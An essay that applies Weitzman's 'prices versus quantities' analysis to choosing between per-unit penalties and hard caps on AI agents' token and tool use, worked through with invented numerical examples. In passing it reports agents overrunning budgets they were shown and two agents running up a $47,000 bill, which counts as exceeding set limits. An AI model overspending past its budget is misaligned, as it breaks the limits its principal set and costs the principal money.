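# Penalties or hard caps on AI agents' resource use: what the economics of prices versus quantities implies

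## Two ways to limit what an AI agent consumes

An AI agent is a computer system, built around an AI model, that works towards a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a web browser, with little or no human supervision. Agents use computing time and money, and the people who run them often want them to use less. They can penalize the agent for each unit it uses, or they can cap its total use. Governments face the same choice with pollution, which they can tax or limit, and economists have studied that choice closely since Martin Weitzman compared a price with a fixed quantity in 1974. How far their conclusions apply to agents depends on whether assumptions that suit factories also suit software.

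### What an agent uses up

The model inside an agent mostly reads and writes text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding tools, and code that connects the tools to the model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "scaffolding". The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers delegation, in which one agent hands parts of its task to others.

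*How the agent loop works*, a programmers' guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a small job in which a model fixes failing tests in a program. The model requests a test run, and the software around it runs the tests and returns three failures. The model then requests two files, reads them, and requests an edit and a second test run. The tests pass, so the model writes a short closing message and stops. Each round trip between the model and the surrounding software is a turn, and each request for a tool is a tool call. This job took three turns and a closing message, but a large job can take dozens of turns.

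Providers charge by the token, a short word or piece of a word, for the text a model reads and writes. Tokens written cost three to eight times as much as tokens read, according to *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026). Simon Willison, on his weblog, gives Google's prices for its Gemini 4 Carbon model as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, both due to double on 1 December 2026.

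Reading still makes up most of an agent's bill. The software resends the whole session history to the model at every turn, so the model rereads a file it opened early on at each later turn. At Google's lower prices, a run that reads two million tokens and writes 20,000 would cost $4 for the reading and 20 cents for the writing, before any discount for repeated text. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 programming problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code does.

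Besides tokens, *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) lists calls to outside services, web searches, rounds of the agent's loop, computing time and money as resources.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it works for and that sets its limits. The principal has the most obvious reason to want the agent to use fewer resources, since it usually pays for them and may find out late how much the agent has used. Ye and Tan describe a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Their account is second-hand, so the details deserve some caution.

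Extra spending also improves accuracy less than one might expect. When Bai and colleagues compared the four runs of one model on the same problem, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, and the expensive runs contained a lot of repeated viewing and editing of the same files. This suggests that additional tokens become less valuable as an agent uses more of them, though it doesn't measure the value of an extra token, since a run may be long because it has gone wrong.

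People other than the principal also have reasons to limit an agent's resource use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) points out that an agent can do harm directly, for example by hacking a website, whereas a chatbot often does harm when somebody acts on its output. An agent with more resources can take more actions, including harmful ones. Even a harmless agent sends requests that other people's servers have to answer, and takes up computing capacity that others could use.

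### Charging for each unit

A resource penalty is a charge per unit of resource used. It is either subtracted from the score the agent is supposed to maximise or billed to the agent or its user. Resource penalties take three forms in practice.

The charge can be a term in the training reward. Developers train many models by letting them attempt tasks, scoring each attempt with a number called the reward, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the reward counts only correct answers, a needless tool call costs the model nothing. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found that tool use grew by 65% over the course of such training. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) gives the simplest reward with a penalty in it:

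reward = Acc(L) − λL

L is the length of the model's reasoning in tokens, Acc(L) is its accuracy at that length, and λ (lambda) is the charge per token. The reward is highest at the length where one more token adds exactly λ to accuracy, so any positive charge makes the model stop before its accuracy peaks. An economist would call this the purpose of the charge, provided that tokens have a cost and λ is close to it, but the paper treats it as a flaw.

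A principal can also state the price in the agent's instructions. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well agents economise, attaches a price list to each task: 18 units for a keyword search of local files, 22 to read a document, 260 for a "deep research" tool and 520 to page a human. Its ideal agent maximises a score that combines a penalty, λ, on total cost C with a hard cap, the budget B. If R is the reward for a correct answer, the score is R − λC for a correct answer, −λC for a wrong one, and minus infinity if C exceeds B. The formula assumes that a trained agent responds to a price as a firm does, which is a separate question.

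The remaining form of penalty is a real bill. Providers' ordinary prices already discourage use, so a resource penalty, strictly speaking, is an extra charge for harm those prices leave out. Users would hardly notice the difference. When Google doubles its prices in December, a customer will face the same incentive as under a surcharge of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The agent may face no incentive, since the bill goes to somebody else, who can respond by giving it shorter tasks or switching to another model.

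### Stopping use at a limit

A hard cap is a limit on resource use that something outside the agent enforces by cutting off further use. Many limits on agents lack this enforcement. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows the model a running countdown of its remaining tokens so that it can pace itself. Anthropic calls this "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and warns that the model may overrun if stopping in the middle of an action would do more damage than finishing it. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strong models often overspent even when they received a budget update after every tool call.

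The countdown also differs from the bill because it counts each piece of text only once, however many times the software sends it back to the model. A principal who sets a budget of 100,000 tokens can therefore be billed for more than that.

Software around the agent can enforce a limit properly. In *Budgets*, a tutorial for Anthropic's customers, Avilla (2026) has an agent write a market survey with a cap of ten cents. The session paused after eleven tool calls, before the agent had written anything. It had spent twelve cents by then, because the platform checks spending only between requests to the model and lets the last request finish. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent resumed and finished at $1.83. The ten-cent cap was binding, meaning that it was below what the agent would otherwise use. The $5 cap did not bind, and the agent would presumably have done the same work without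 it. A penalty, by contrast, applies from the first token.

Enforced caps are widely available but often off by default. Docker's *Budget* lets a user limit the money, tokens or working time of a run, but each is unlimited unless the user sets a limit. Anthropic's agent toolkit does the same with its limits on turns and spending. Ye and Tan compared eight other toolkits and found that all could limit rounds and running time and most could limit tokens, but none had a proper budget for cost.

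Developers use caps during training too. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) notes that a small fixed allowance of tool calls can cut off good solutions to problems that need many steps, and that a heavy penalty early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether.

### What one more unit is worth

Whoever chooses the size of a penalty or cap needs to know two quantities. Marginal benefit is the value of the work gained from one more unit of resource, minus the unit's ordinary purchase price. Marginal harm is the damage that one more unit does to others or to the principal. The table gives both for an imaginary agent that uses tokens in blocks of 100,000. The figures are invented for illustration.

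| Block | Marginal benefit ($) | Marginal harm ($) | Total benefit minus total harm so far ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| 7 | −1 | 7 | 7 |

Each block adds less benefit than the one before because the agent does the most useful work first. We assume each block also does more harm than the one before, which seems reasonable for a server under growing load but is less obvious for other kinds of harm. An agent that considers only the value of its work, and not the harm, will use six blocks, because the sixth still brings in a dollar and the seventh costs more than it yields. Four blocks would be best for everyone taken together.

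The harm that the agent leaves out of its decision is an externality. Hsu's *Prices versus quantities*, a chapter of an encyclopedia of environmental law, defines an externality as an effect on someone other than the decision-maker that the decision-maker does not consider. With AI agents, the person affected can be the principal, who suffers if, say, the agent deletes the wrong files. The purchase price of the tokens is counted in the benefit column, so an agent that also ignores the price will go past block six. The two agents that ran up the $47,000 bill had presumably been using tokens of negative marginal benefit for most of their eleven days.

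Either a penalty or a cap can bring the agent back to four blocks. If each block carries a $4 penalty, the agent still gains from using the fourth block, which is worth $5, but not the fifth, which is worth $3. A cap of four blocks sets the limit directly.

### Taxes, permits and their counterparts

The penalty is the older idea. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou proposed taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to others, so that whoever decides on it has to take that harm into account. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. In 1968, John Dales proposed in *Pollution, Property and Prices* that the authorities fix the total amount of pollution, divide it into permits and let polluters trade them. Trading moves the permits to the polluters whose emissions are most expensive to cut, and the others do the cutting. This became cap-and-trade, which the United States applied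 to sulphur dioxide under a 1990 law and the European Union applies to greenhouse gases. Hsu notes that a tax sets the price of pollution and affects its quantity only indirectly, while a trading system does the reverse.

Economists usually describe a polluter's side of the problem by its abatement cost, the cost of emitting one unit less. This equals the marginal benefit of the unit given up. For the agent in the table, cutting from six blocks to five loses a dollar's worth of work, and cutting from five to four loses another three dollars' worth.

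| Pollution | AI agent |
|---|---|
| Polluter | The agent, acting for its principal |
| Emissions | Tokens, tool calls, money or computing time used |
| Abatement cost | Value of the work lost when the agent uses less |
| Environmental damage | Harm to others or to the principal |
| Regulator | Whoever sets the limit: the principal, a software provider, perhaps a government |
| Pigouvian tax | Resource penalty |
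| Emissions limit | Hard cap |
| Tradable permit | Tradable budget: a share of a total cap that one agent or firm can pass or sell to another |

The analogy with pollution control holds better in some rows than in others. A factory pays a tax out of its own profits, but an agent has no profits, so a penalty can change its behaviour only through its training or its instructions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas the harm from a thousand tokens depends on what the agent does with them. The analogy in the last row is also weak, because a limit like Avilla's applies to a single session and nobody can trade it, so it is closer to a limit on one chimney than to cap-and-trade.

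The two instruments came out equal in the example because the limit-setter knew both the value and the harm of each block. Hsu notes more generally that taxes and trading systems differ little in theory when there is no uncertainty and no trouble with enforcement. In practice, the limit-setter has to choose the penalty or the cap before the work starts. If the job turns out harder than expected, so that every block is worth more than the table shows, the agent will use more than four blocks under the penalty but stop at four under the cap. Either could be a mistake, depending on how fast the harm rises. The question is then which instrument leads to smaller mistakes when the limit-setter does not know exactly what extra resources are worth or what harm they do.

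## Weitzman's comparison of a price and a fixed quantity

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman considered a central planner in a large organisation, such as a firm or a whole economy, who wants to control one activity. Pollution was one of his examples. The planner can send a single instruction to the people who carry out the activity, either a price, to which they respond as they see fit, or a quantity, which they must deliver. Weitzman thought that economists tended to favour prices and other people direct orders, and that neither group had a good general reason. He rejected the claim that prices require less information, because a planner must know the same things to set the right price as to set the right quantity. He set aside politics, law and the cost of enforcement, though any of these can decide the choice in practice, and asked which instruction gives the larger expected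 net benefit.

### When the limit-setter knows everything

For an AI agent, the planner is whoever sets the limit. Let r be the agent's token use in millions. Suppose the marginal benefit of another million tokens is 12 − r dollars and the marginal harm is 2 + 0.25r dollars. These figures are invented, and the calculations with them apply Weitzman's model but do not come from a published source.

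Marginal benefit equals marginal cost when 12 − r = 2 + 0.25r, which gives r = 8, where both are $4 per million tokens. The gap between them starts at $10 and shrinks steadily to zero over those eight million tokens, so total net benefit is half of 10 times 8, or $40.

As in the earlier example with blocks of tokens, an order to use eight million tokens and a charge of $4 per million both lead to this result. If harm rises much faster, say at 2 + 3r, the best use is 2.5 million tokens and net benefit is $12.50. The limit-setter can again reach this result with either instrument, by ordering that amount or by charging $9.50 per million.

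The equivalence depends on marginal benefit falling as use grows. Weitzman points out that otherwise there may be no price that leads to the quantity the planner wants. For example, if every million tokens were worth exactly $6 to the agent, it would use as many as it could get at a charge of $5.99 per million and none at $6.01, so no charge would make it settle on eight million tokens.

### What the model assumes

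The two instruments give different results once the limit-setter is unsure what the work is worth. Let marginal benefit be 12 + θ − r, where θ (theta) is a demand shock that equals +2 or −2 with equal probability. A programming agent might find that a bug is harder to fix than it looked, so extra tokens are worth more than expected, or that the bug is trivial, so they are worth less. In the model, the agent learns θ, but the limit-setter knows only the probabilities. Weitzman thought of θ mostly as a gap in the planner's information, and he noted that even the engineers closest to production could not say beforehand exactly what each level of output would cost.

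The limit-setter sends one message before anyone knows θ, and that message stays in force for a while. An ideal message would depend on θ, setting use at 9.6 million tokens if θ is +2 and 6.4 million if θ is −2, for an average net benefit of $41.60. Weitzman ruled out such messages because they are expensive to draw up and hard to understand, and noted that the planner often can't check θ. He also ruled out a charge that rises with use, though a charge equal to marginal harm at every level of use would lead the agent to choose 9.6 or 6.4 million by itself.

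How reasonable that restriction is depends on who receives the message. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, which borrows the 1974 paper's title, describes the original set-up as best suited to regulators with a lot of information and few instruments, and argues that many real regulators have little information and many instruments. A rising charge is awkward to collect from thousands of factories, but it takes only a few lines of code in a program that meters an agent's tokens. Comparing one price with one quantity is still useful for agents because people mostly use those two instruments.

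The model also assumes that the agent maximises its benefit minus the charge, as a firm would. Under a fixed quantity, the model assumes that the agent uses exactly the amount set, even when it would rather use less.

The marginal benefit and marginal harm curves are straight lines near the best quantity, and θ moves the marginal benefit line up or down without changing its slope. Marginal benefit falls with use at rate b, and marginal harm rises at rate d. In the example, b is 1 and d is either 0.25 or 3. Weitzman justified the straight lines by assuming that the uncertainty is small, so that use stays near the best quantity.

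The last assumption is that the limit-setter may also be wrong about harm, but that this error is unrelated to θ. Uncertainty about harm then does not affect the comparison. The assumption fails if, for instance, the jobs on which an agent wants the most tokens are also those on which each token does the most damage, and that would count in favour of a fixed quantity.

In a later paper, *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, Weitzman (2018) wrote that assumptions of this kind impose "a tremendous amount of structure", and that the questions are difficult to treat simply without them. He also surveyed the work that had relaxed them one at a time, for example by bending the curves, and judged that the main result had largely survived.

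### Deriving the advantage of prices

Let r̂ be the best fixed quantity, at which expected marginal benefit equals marginal harm, and let m be their common value there. In the example with slowly rising harm, r̂ is 8 and m is 4. The two lines are then

marginal benefit = m + θ − b(r − r̂)

marginal harm = m + d(r − r̂)

Under a fixed quantity the agent uses r̂ whatever θ turns out to be. Under a penalty p it uses tokens until its marginal benefit has fallen to p. Setting the first line equal to p and solving for r gives

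r = r̂ + (m + θ − p)/b

The best penalty is m. The limit-setter can't adjust the charge to θ, so it does best to charge the harm that the last token does on average. With a charge of m, the agent's average use is r̂, where marginal harm is m, so its use for a given shock θ is r̂ + θ/b.

Now suppose that θ is positive, and consider what the extra θ/b units add. The first of them has a marginal benefit of m + θ and the last a marginal benefit of m, so on average they are worth m + θ/2. Marginal harm rises from m to m + dθ/b over the same stretch, so the average harm is m + dθ/(2b). The m cancels, and the net gain over the fixed quantity is

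(θ/b) × (θ/2 − dθ/(2b)) = θ²(b − d)/(2b²)

If θ is negative, the agent gives up units that are worth less than m and spares harm that is also less than m, and the same expression results. The average of θ² is its variance, σ². The advantage of prices, which is the expected net benefit under the best penalty minus that under the best fixed quantity, is therefore

Δ = σ²(b − d)/(2b²)

Whether a penalty or a fixed quantity is better depends only on the slopes of marginal benefit and marginal harm. A penalty is better if marginal benefit falls faster than marginal harm rises, and a fixed quantity is better if marginal harm rises faster. The amount of uncertainty affects how much the choice matters, but not which instrument is better.

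Weitzman's own version, his equation 20, looks different:

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

Weitzman followed the convention that the planner controls something desirable, so his quantity is clean air, not smoke. The counterpart here is tokens left unused. The cost of leaving tokens unused is the work that doesn't get done, so C″, the slope of his marginal cost, is b. The benefit is the harm avoided. Each further token left unused avoids less harm, because the worst harm is avoided first, so B″ is −d. Substituting these values gives the formula above. His rule that quantities are better when "benefits" curve more than "costs" is easy to misread, because it refers to the benefits of restraint. The 2018 paper also uses the letter b for the slope of the marginal benefit of cutting pollution, which is d here.

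### The example with a demand shock

The table applies this to the agent, with θ at +2 or −2. The rows marked "ideal" show what a limit-setter who knew θ would choose.

| Marginal harm ($) | Instrument | Use if θ = −2 (millions) | Use if θ = +2 (millions) | Average net benefit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 0.25r | Fixed quantity of 8 | 8 | 8 | 40.00 |
| 2 + 0.25r | Penalty of $4 | 6 | 10 | 41.50 |
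| 2 + 0.25r | Ideal | 6.4 | 9.6 | 41.60 |
| 2 + 3r | Fixed quantity of 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.50 |
| 2 + 3r | Penalty of $9.50 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 8.50 |
| 2 + 3r | Ideal | 2 | 3 | 13.00 |

When harm rises slowly, the penalty gives $1.50 more than the fixed quantity, as the formula predicts (σ² is 4, and 4 × 0.75/2 = 1.5). The penalty lets the agent use a good deal more on a hard job than on an easy one, as it should. The agent uses slightly too much on the hard job, because the $4 charge is less than the harm at ten million tokens, which is $4.50 per million. When harm rises quickly, the penalty gives $4 less than the fixed quantity, because ideal use varies only between two and three million tokens, while use under the penalty varies between half a million and 4.5 million.

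When a shock θ arrives, ideal use changes by θ/(b + d). Under a fixed quantity, use doesn't change, so the error is θ/(b + d). Under a penalty, use changes by θ/b, which is too much, and the error is d/b times the error under the fixed quantity. Losses grow with the square of the error. In the first case, the penalty's error is a quarter as large as the fixed quantity's, so the penalty loses 10 cents relative to the ideal, compared with $1.60 for the fixed quantity. In the second case, the penalty's error is three times as large, so it loses $4.50, compared with 50 cents.

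### Extreme cases

If each unit does the same harm however many the agent uses, so that d is zero, the limit-setter can charge exactly that harm per unit, and the agent will make the right choice on every job. Weitzman thought it would be foolish to set a quantity in this case. With b at 1 and θ at ±2, a penalty can gain at most $2 over a fixed quantity.

A penalty works badly if harm rises very steeply. Weitzman's example is pollution that is about to make a river unfit for swimming, where a little more or less makes a great difference. He also considers an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would find the cheapest planes, but too few might turn up, so he thought it better to order the right number even at a higher cost. He expected harm to rise steeply wherever production needs close coordination, as when a shortage of one kind of ball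 bearing leaves other machines idle. A comparable case for AI agents would be a server that handles their requests up to its capacity and then fails for all its users.

A penalty also does badly if b is close to zero, meaning that each extra million tokens is almost as useful to the agent as the last. Small errors in the charge then have large effects on use. If marginal benefit fell by ten cents per million tokens instead of a dollar, a shock of $2 would move use by 20 million tokens instead of two million. With harm rising at the slow rate of 0.25, the penalty was $1.50 better than the cap before. By the formula, it is now $30 worse, provided the job is large enough for use to fall by 20 million tokens without reaching zero.

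When b is very large, the choice between a price and a quantity hardly matters. An agent that needs about three million tokens for a job, and has no use for more, will use about that many whether it faces a moderate charge or an order to use three million. Weitzman suggested that considerations outside the model should decide such cases. For an agent, these might include whether its use is easier to meter or to cut off.

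According to the formula, a penalty is much worse than a fixed quantity if d is very large or b is very small. It is much better only if b and d are both tiny and d is the smaller of the two. Weitzman concluded that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can. He thought planners who are unsure about the slopes will often prefer a quantity, the more conservative choice, because it avoids very bad mistakes. He also showed that uncertainty about how strongly producers respond to a price further weakens the case for using one.

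This argument concerns the worst outcomes, so it doesn't make a quantity the better choice on average. A limit-setter who is confident that harm rises slowly and that the agent's need for tokens tapers off has no reason to give up the gains from a penalty just because the curves are steep in other cases. The argument is stronger for a limit-setter who is deploying a new kind of agent and has little idea of either slope.

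### A ceiling is different from an order

Weitzman's fixed quantity is an order that the agent has to fulfil exactly. A hard cap sets only a maximum, so an agent that finishes early leaves the rest of its allowance unused. Brozović, Sunding and Zilberman (2004), in *Prices versus Quantities Reconsidered*, compare such a limit to a speed limit, which does not affect people who drive slowly anyway. They found that nearly all studies in the thirty years after 1974 had treated quantity limits as exact orders.

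The distinction makes no difference in the table. Without a limit the agent would use 10 or 14 million tokens, depending on θ, so a cap of eight million or less binds in both cases. The distinction matters when the shocks are larger. Suppose harm again rises slowly, at 2 + 0.25r, but θ is +6 or −6. Without a limit the agent would use 18 million tokens on a hard job and six million on an easy one.

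| Instrument | Use if θ = −6 (millions) | Use if θ = +6 (millions) | Average net benefit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to use exactly 8 | 8 | 8 | 40.00 |
| Ceiling of 8 | 6 | 8 | 44.75 |
| Ceiling of 12.8 | 6 | 12.8 | 51.95 |
| Penalty of $4 | 2 | 14 | 53.50 |
| Ideal | 3.2 | 12.8 | 54.40 |

An order to use eight million tokens makes the agent waste two million on the easy job, which does $8 more harm than good. Under a ceiling of eight million, the agent stops at six million. Because the ceiling doesn't affect easy jobs, the limit-setter can set it at the best amount for a hard job, which is 12.8 million tokens, where 18 − r = 2 + 0.25r.

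The penalty beats the order by $13.50, as the formula gives, and still beats the better ceiling, but by only $1.55. In this case, the formula overstates almost ninefold the penalty's advantage over a ceiling, which is the kind of cap people actually put on agents.

A ceiling can do better than a penalty even when the slopes favour the penalty. Suppose that θ is −6 on five jobs out of six and +30 on the sixth, with the same harm as before. The best penalty is still $4, and it gives an average net benefit of $107.50. A ceiling of 32 million tokens, which is the right amount for the hard jobs, gives $107.92. The penalty does worse because $4 is much too low for the hard jobs, where the agent uses 38 million tokens, and raising it would stop useful work on the easy ones. The ceiling's advantage is only 42 cents, but Weitzman's rule clearly favours the penalty here, since marginal benefit falls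 four times as fast as marginal harm rises.

Brozović and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a model of firms that have either high or low demand for a polluting input. They kept Weitzman's straight lines and changed only the meaning of the quantity limit. The range of cases in which a ceiling is the best instrument grew with the share of low-demand firms. They also point out that the mathematics is the same for many different firms as for one firm whose type the regulator doesn't know. The example can therefore describe one job of unknown difficulty, or one limit that a company applies to many jobs, most of them small.

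Kang gives another argument for ceilings. The regulator in that paper knows how much people want of a harmful good and the average harm per unit, but not whether heavy users do more harm per unit than light users. It can choose any schedule of charges, and it judges each policy by the worst outcome consistent with what it knows. The best policy is then a ceiling with no charge below it. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the heaviest users, so charging everyone else reduces useful consumption without improving the worst case. A limit-setter who can put rough probabilities on the possible outcomes may find this overcautious, because it ignores how likely the worst case is.

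The formula can also understate the value of penalties, because it lets use fall below zero. With the steep harm curve, 2 + 3r, and θ at ±6, it makes a fixed quantity $36 better than a penalty. That figure assumes the agent uses minus 3.5 million tokens on an easy job. In reality the agent can only decline the job, and once the limit-setter allows for this, the best penalty is $14 per million tokens. The agent then uses four million tokens on a hard job and none on an easy one, where the first tokens are worth only $6 per million. The average net benefit is $16, against $12.50 for the best cap, even though marginal harm rises three times as fast as marginal benefit falls.

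The penalty does better here because it keeps the agent from taking jobs that are barely worth doing, whereas a cap allows every job the same amount. Goodkind and Coggins (2015), in *The Weitzman price corner*, describe this effect for a polluting industry that responds to a tax by cutting its emissions either completely or not at all. They found that it gives a tax an extra advantage when costs are very uncertain, and that it can change the recommendation from a quantity to a tax.

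Ceilings and zero use cause problems for the formula only when θ is large compared with the curves, a case Weitzman excluded by assuming small uncertainty. Because σ² multiplies the whole formula, smaller shocks make the rule about slopes more reliable but also make the choice between the instruments matter less. It would be unwise to assume that the shocks are small for AI agents. Bai and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same job differed widely in cost, though partly because of waste, and costs presumably vary more between different jobs.

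## What uncertainty about harm changes, and what it does not

Weitzman's formula for the advantage of prices includes the variance of the demand shock but not the limit-setter's uncertainty about harm. This may seem odd, since someone who deploys an AI agent can usually judge the value of its work more easily than the damage it might do. Kaplow (2010), in *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change*, called it a mistake to think that uncertainty about harm favours a quantity, a view he said many economists seem to hold. How far his criticism holds for a single fixed charge depends on whether the limit-setter is unsure how harmful tokens are in general, how quickly the harm grows with use, or at what point something breaks.

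### The level of harm

Suppose that, for the agent with slowly rising harm of 2 + 0.25r dollars per million tokens, the 2 is equally likely to be 0.50 or 3.50. Each million tokens then does $1.50 more or less harm than expected, however many the agent uses. Expected marginal harm stays the same, so the best fixed quantity is still eight million tokens and the best penalty is still $4 per million.

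With the fixed quantity, net benefit is $28 if harm is high and $52 if it is low. With the penalty, the agent uses six or ten million tokens depending on the job, an average of eight million, and net benefit averages $29.50 if harm is high and $53.50 if it is low. Averaging over both possibilities gives $40 for the fixed quantity and $41.50 for the penalty, the same as before.

The error about harm does not affect the comparison between a penalty and a cap, because the damage falls on somebody else and the agent uses the same number of tokens whether the damage is large or small. If the limit-setter knew the level of harm, it would aim for 1.2 million tokens more or fewer and gain 90 cents on average with either instrument. Weitzman wrote that uncertainty of this kind affects the two instruments "equally adversely", provided that it is unrelated to the demand shock.

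### The slope of harm

Suppose the limit-setter thinks marginal harm is equally likely to be 2 + 0.25r or 2 + 3r, the slow and steep curves from the earlier example. Expected marginal harm is then 2 + 1.625r. Marginal benefit falls at a rate of 1, so by the formula a fixed quantity is better than a penalty by $1.25. The advantage would be the same if the limit-setter knew the slope was 1.625.

The choice between the two instruments depends only on the average slope, but a small chance of a steep curve raises that average a lot. The instruments perform equally well when the average slope is 1, which happens when the steep curve has a probability of 27%. A limit-setter who thinks the slow curve is twice as likely as the steep one should therefore choose the quantity.

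Weitzman worked this out in a footnote that treats both slopes as uncertain. The spread of possible harm slopes did not affect the result, but uncertainty about how producers respond to a price did. The effect is modest in the example. If the agent might respond to the charge half as strongly as expected or one and a half times as strongly, the penalty's advantage under the slow harm curve falls from $1.50 to about $1.38.

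Comparing policies by their average results requires probabilities, and a limit-setter may have none that it trusts. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, considers a regulator who has a set of possible probability distributions and judges each policy by its worst expected result. If the regulator knows only upper and lower bounds on the cost of cutting emissions and on the slope of that cost, the best quantity is never worse than the best price, whatever the regulator knows about harm. For AI agents, a penalty does badly when many tokens are each worth slightly less than the charge. The agent gives up all of them, including many whose harm would have been far below the charge.

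Kang applies the worst-case reasoning behind the earlier argument for ceilings to a version of Weitzman's problem in which every unit does the same, uncertain amount of harm. Weitzman's formula favours a price most strongly in this case. But if the regulator knows only the average harm per unit and the distribution of the industry's costs, the best policy is a fixed quantity. The harm per unit might be highest when the industry finds it hardest to cut back, and a price would then let the industry pollute most when pollution is most harmful.

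I expect Hill's argument to matter less for agents than for carbon, because a principal can run the same job with several allowances and see how the value of the work changes. The principal can't do this for harm that has never happened, so Kang's argument has more force here, at least for someone setting limits who wants a guarantee.

### A cliff at a known point

Some harm happens all at once when use passes a threshold. Suppose, again with invented figures, that tokens do no damage until use passes nine million, and then something breaks and causes a single loss of $40. The marginal benefit is still 12 + θ − r, with θ at +2 on hard jobs and −2 on easy ones. Without a limit, the agent would use 14 million tokens on hard jobs and ten million on easy ones, so it would cause the loss every time.

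A cap of nine million tokens prevents the loss on both kinds of job and gives an average net benefit of $67.50. No other policy could do better, because nine million is the best amount for both jobs. A penalty has to be $5 to keep the agent to nine million on a hard job, but that penalty cuts it to five million on an easy one. The agent then leaves out $12 worth of harmless work, and the average net benefit is $61.50. A $1 penalty would allow the full nine million on the easy job but would let the hard job run to 13 million and cause the loss, which is worse.

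In a textbook chapter on uncertainty, Sterner recommends permits for pollution that does little damage below a threshold and a lot above it. He notes that the right tax would be hard to estimate and would keep pushing polluters to cut emissions even once they were below the threshold. The easy job in the example shows the drawback of this pressure.

Weitzman's formula gives the wrong answer here. Marginal harm is zero just below and just above nine million tokens, so a limit-setter who measured its slope at either place would find d = 0. The formula would then put the penalty $2 ahead of the cap, when it is actually $6 behind.

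### A cliff at an unknown point

Suppose the loss is still $40, but the limit-setter knows only that the threshold is somewhere between four and 14 million tokens, all points equally likely. Each million tokens after the fourth has a one in ten chance of crossing the threshold, so expected marginal harm is a constant $4 per million. A penalty of $4 per million tokens is therefore optimal on every job. The agent uses ten million tokens on a hard job and six million on an easy one, for an average net benefit of $50. The best cap, eight million tokens, gives an average of $48.

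If the loss is $1,000, each million tokens after the fourth does $100 of expected harm, far more than any of the work is worth. The cap and the penalty must therefore both keep the agent at four million tokens or fewer. A cap of four million gives an average of $40. The penalty has to be $10 per million tokens to restrain the agent on the hard job, but at that rate it does no work on the easy one, so the average is $24.

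| Loss ($) | Threshold (millions of tokens) | Best cap (millions) | Net benefit with cap ($) | Best penalty ($) | Net benefit with penalty ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 9 | 67.50 | 5 | 61.50 |
| 40 | 4 to 14 | 8 | 48.00 | 4 | 50.00 |
| 80 | 4 to 14 | 4 | 40.00 | 6 | 40.00 |
| 1,000 | 4 to 14 | 4 | 40.00 | 10 | 24.00 |

The penalty does better than the cap until the loss from crossing the threshold reaches $80, after which the cap does better. At $80, the expected harm of going just beyond four million tokens is $8 per million, which equals the average marginal benefit there. If the loss is larger, the best cap is low enough to rule out crossing the threshold. If it is smaller, some risk is worth taking, and a penalty allows more of it on the jobs that benefit most from extra tokens.

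Better knowledge of where the threshold lies also favours the cap. If the loss is $40 and the range of possible thresholds is centred on nine million tokens, the cap is better once that range is narrower than about 6.4 million tokens.

The cap works with the $1,000 loss only because the limit-setter knows that the first four million tokens are safe. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere from the first token to the fourteen-millionth, expected marginal harm would be the same throughout, and a penalty equal to it would be right on every job, however large the loss. With a $1,000 loss, that penalty would stop the agent from working at all, and the best cap would be zero.

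The two cases with a $40 loss show when Weitzman's straight-line approximation is good enough. Under a penalty, the agent's use varies by two million tokens either side of its average. When the threshold may be anywhere from four to 14 million, use ranges from six to ten million. Expected marginal harm is constant over that range, so the formula correctly gives the penalty a $2 advantage over a cap. The formula fails when the range includes a sudden jump in marginal harm. Weitzman's river on the verge of becoming unfit for swimming is such a case, and he wrote that it isn't worthwhile to "fool around" with prices there.

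Kaplow argues that such jumps disappear once the regulator averages over many possible thresholds, and that expected marginal harm will almost certainly be a smooth curve. The jump at four million in the example does come from assuming that the odds begin abruptly. But a smooth curve can still be steep enough for a single charge to do badly. If expected marginal harm climbed from zero to $100 over one million tokens, its slope would be 100 times that of marginal benefit. Kaplow objects to Weitzman's assumption of a single fixed charge and proposes one that rises with expected marginal harm. At a known cliff, that charge becomes infinite and so amounts to a cap. Weisbach, a legal scholar who also compared carbon taxes with permits, similarly concluded that tipping points seem to make the two differ mostly because people make unjustified assumptions about how each would be designed.

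### What climate economists have found

Climate economists have studied thresholds because warming might set off a sudden and irreversible change. Some give the same intuition as the example with a known cliff. In *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, Newell and Pizer (2000) explain Weitzman's result by saying that steep marginal benefits of control imply a dangerous threshold, which a quantity limit enforces efficiently.

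Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, compared carbon taxes with emissions limits using a model of the world economy and climate that included more than a thousand possible states of the world. He made damage depend on warming raised to some power. With a power of two, damage grows gradually, and the best tax gained $138 billion while the best limit gained $20 billion. With a power of 12, damage is negligible up to three degrees of warming and ruins the economy beyond four. The limit then gained about $600 billion more than the tax, but each policy gained more than $34 trillion. The two policies performed equally well at a power of six, where six degrees of warming costs about half of world output.

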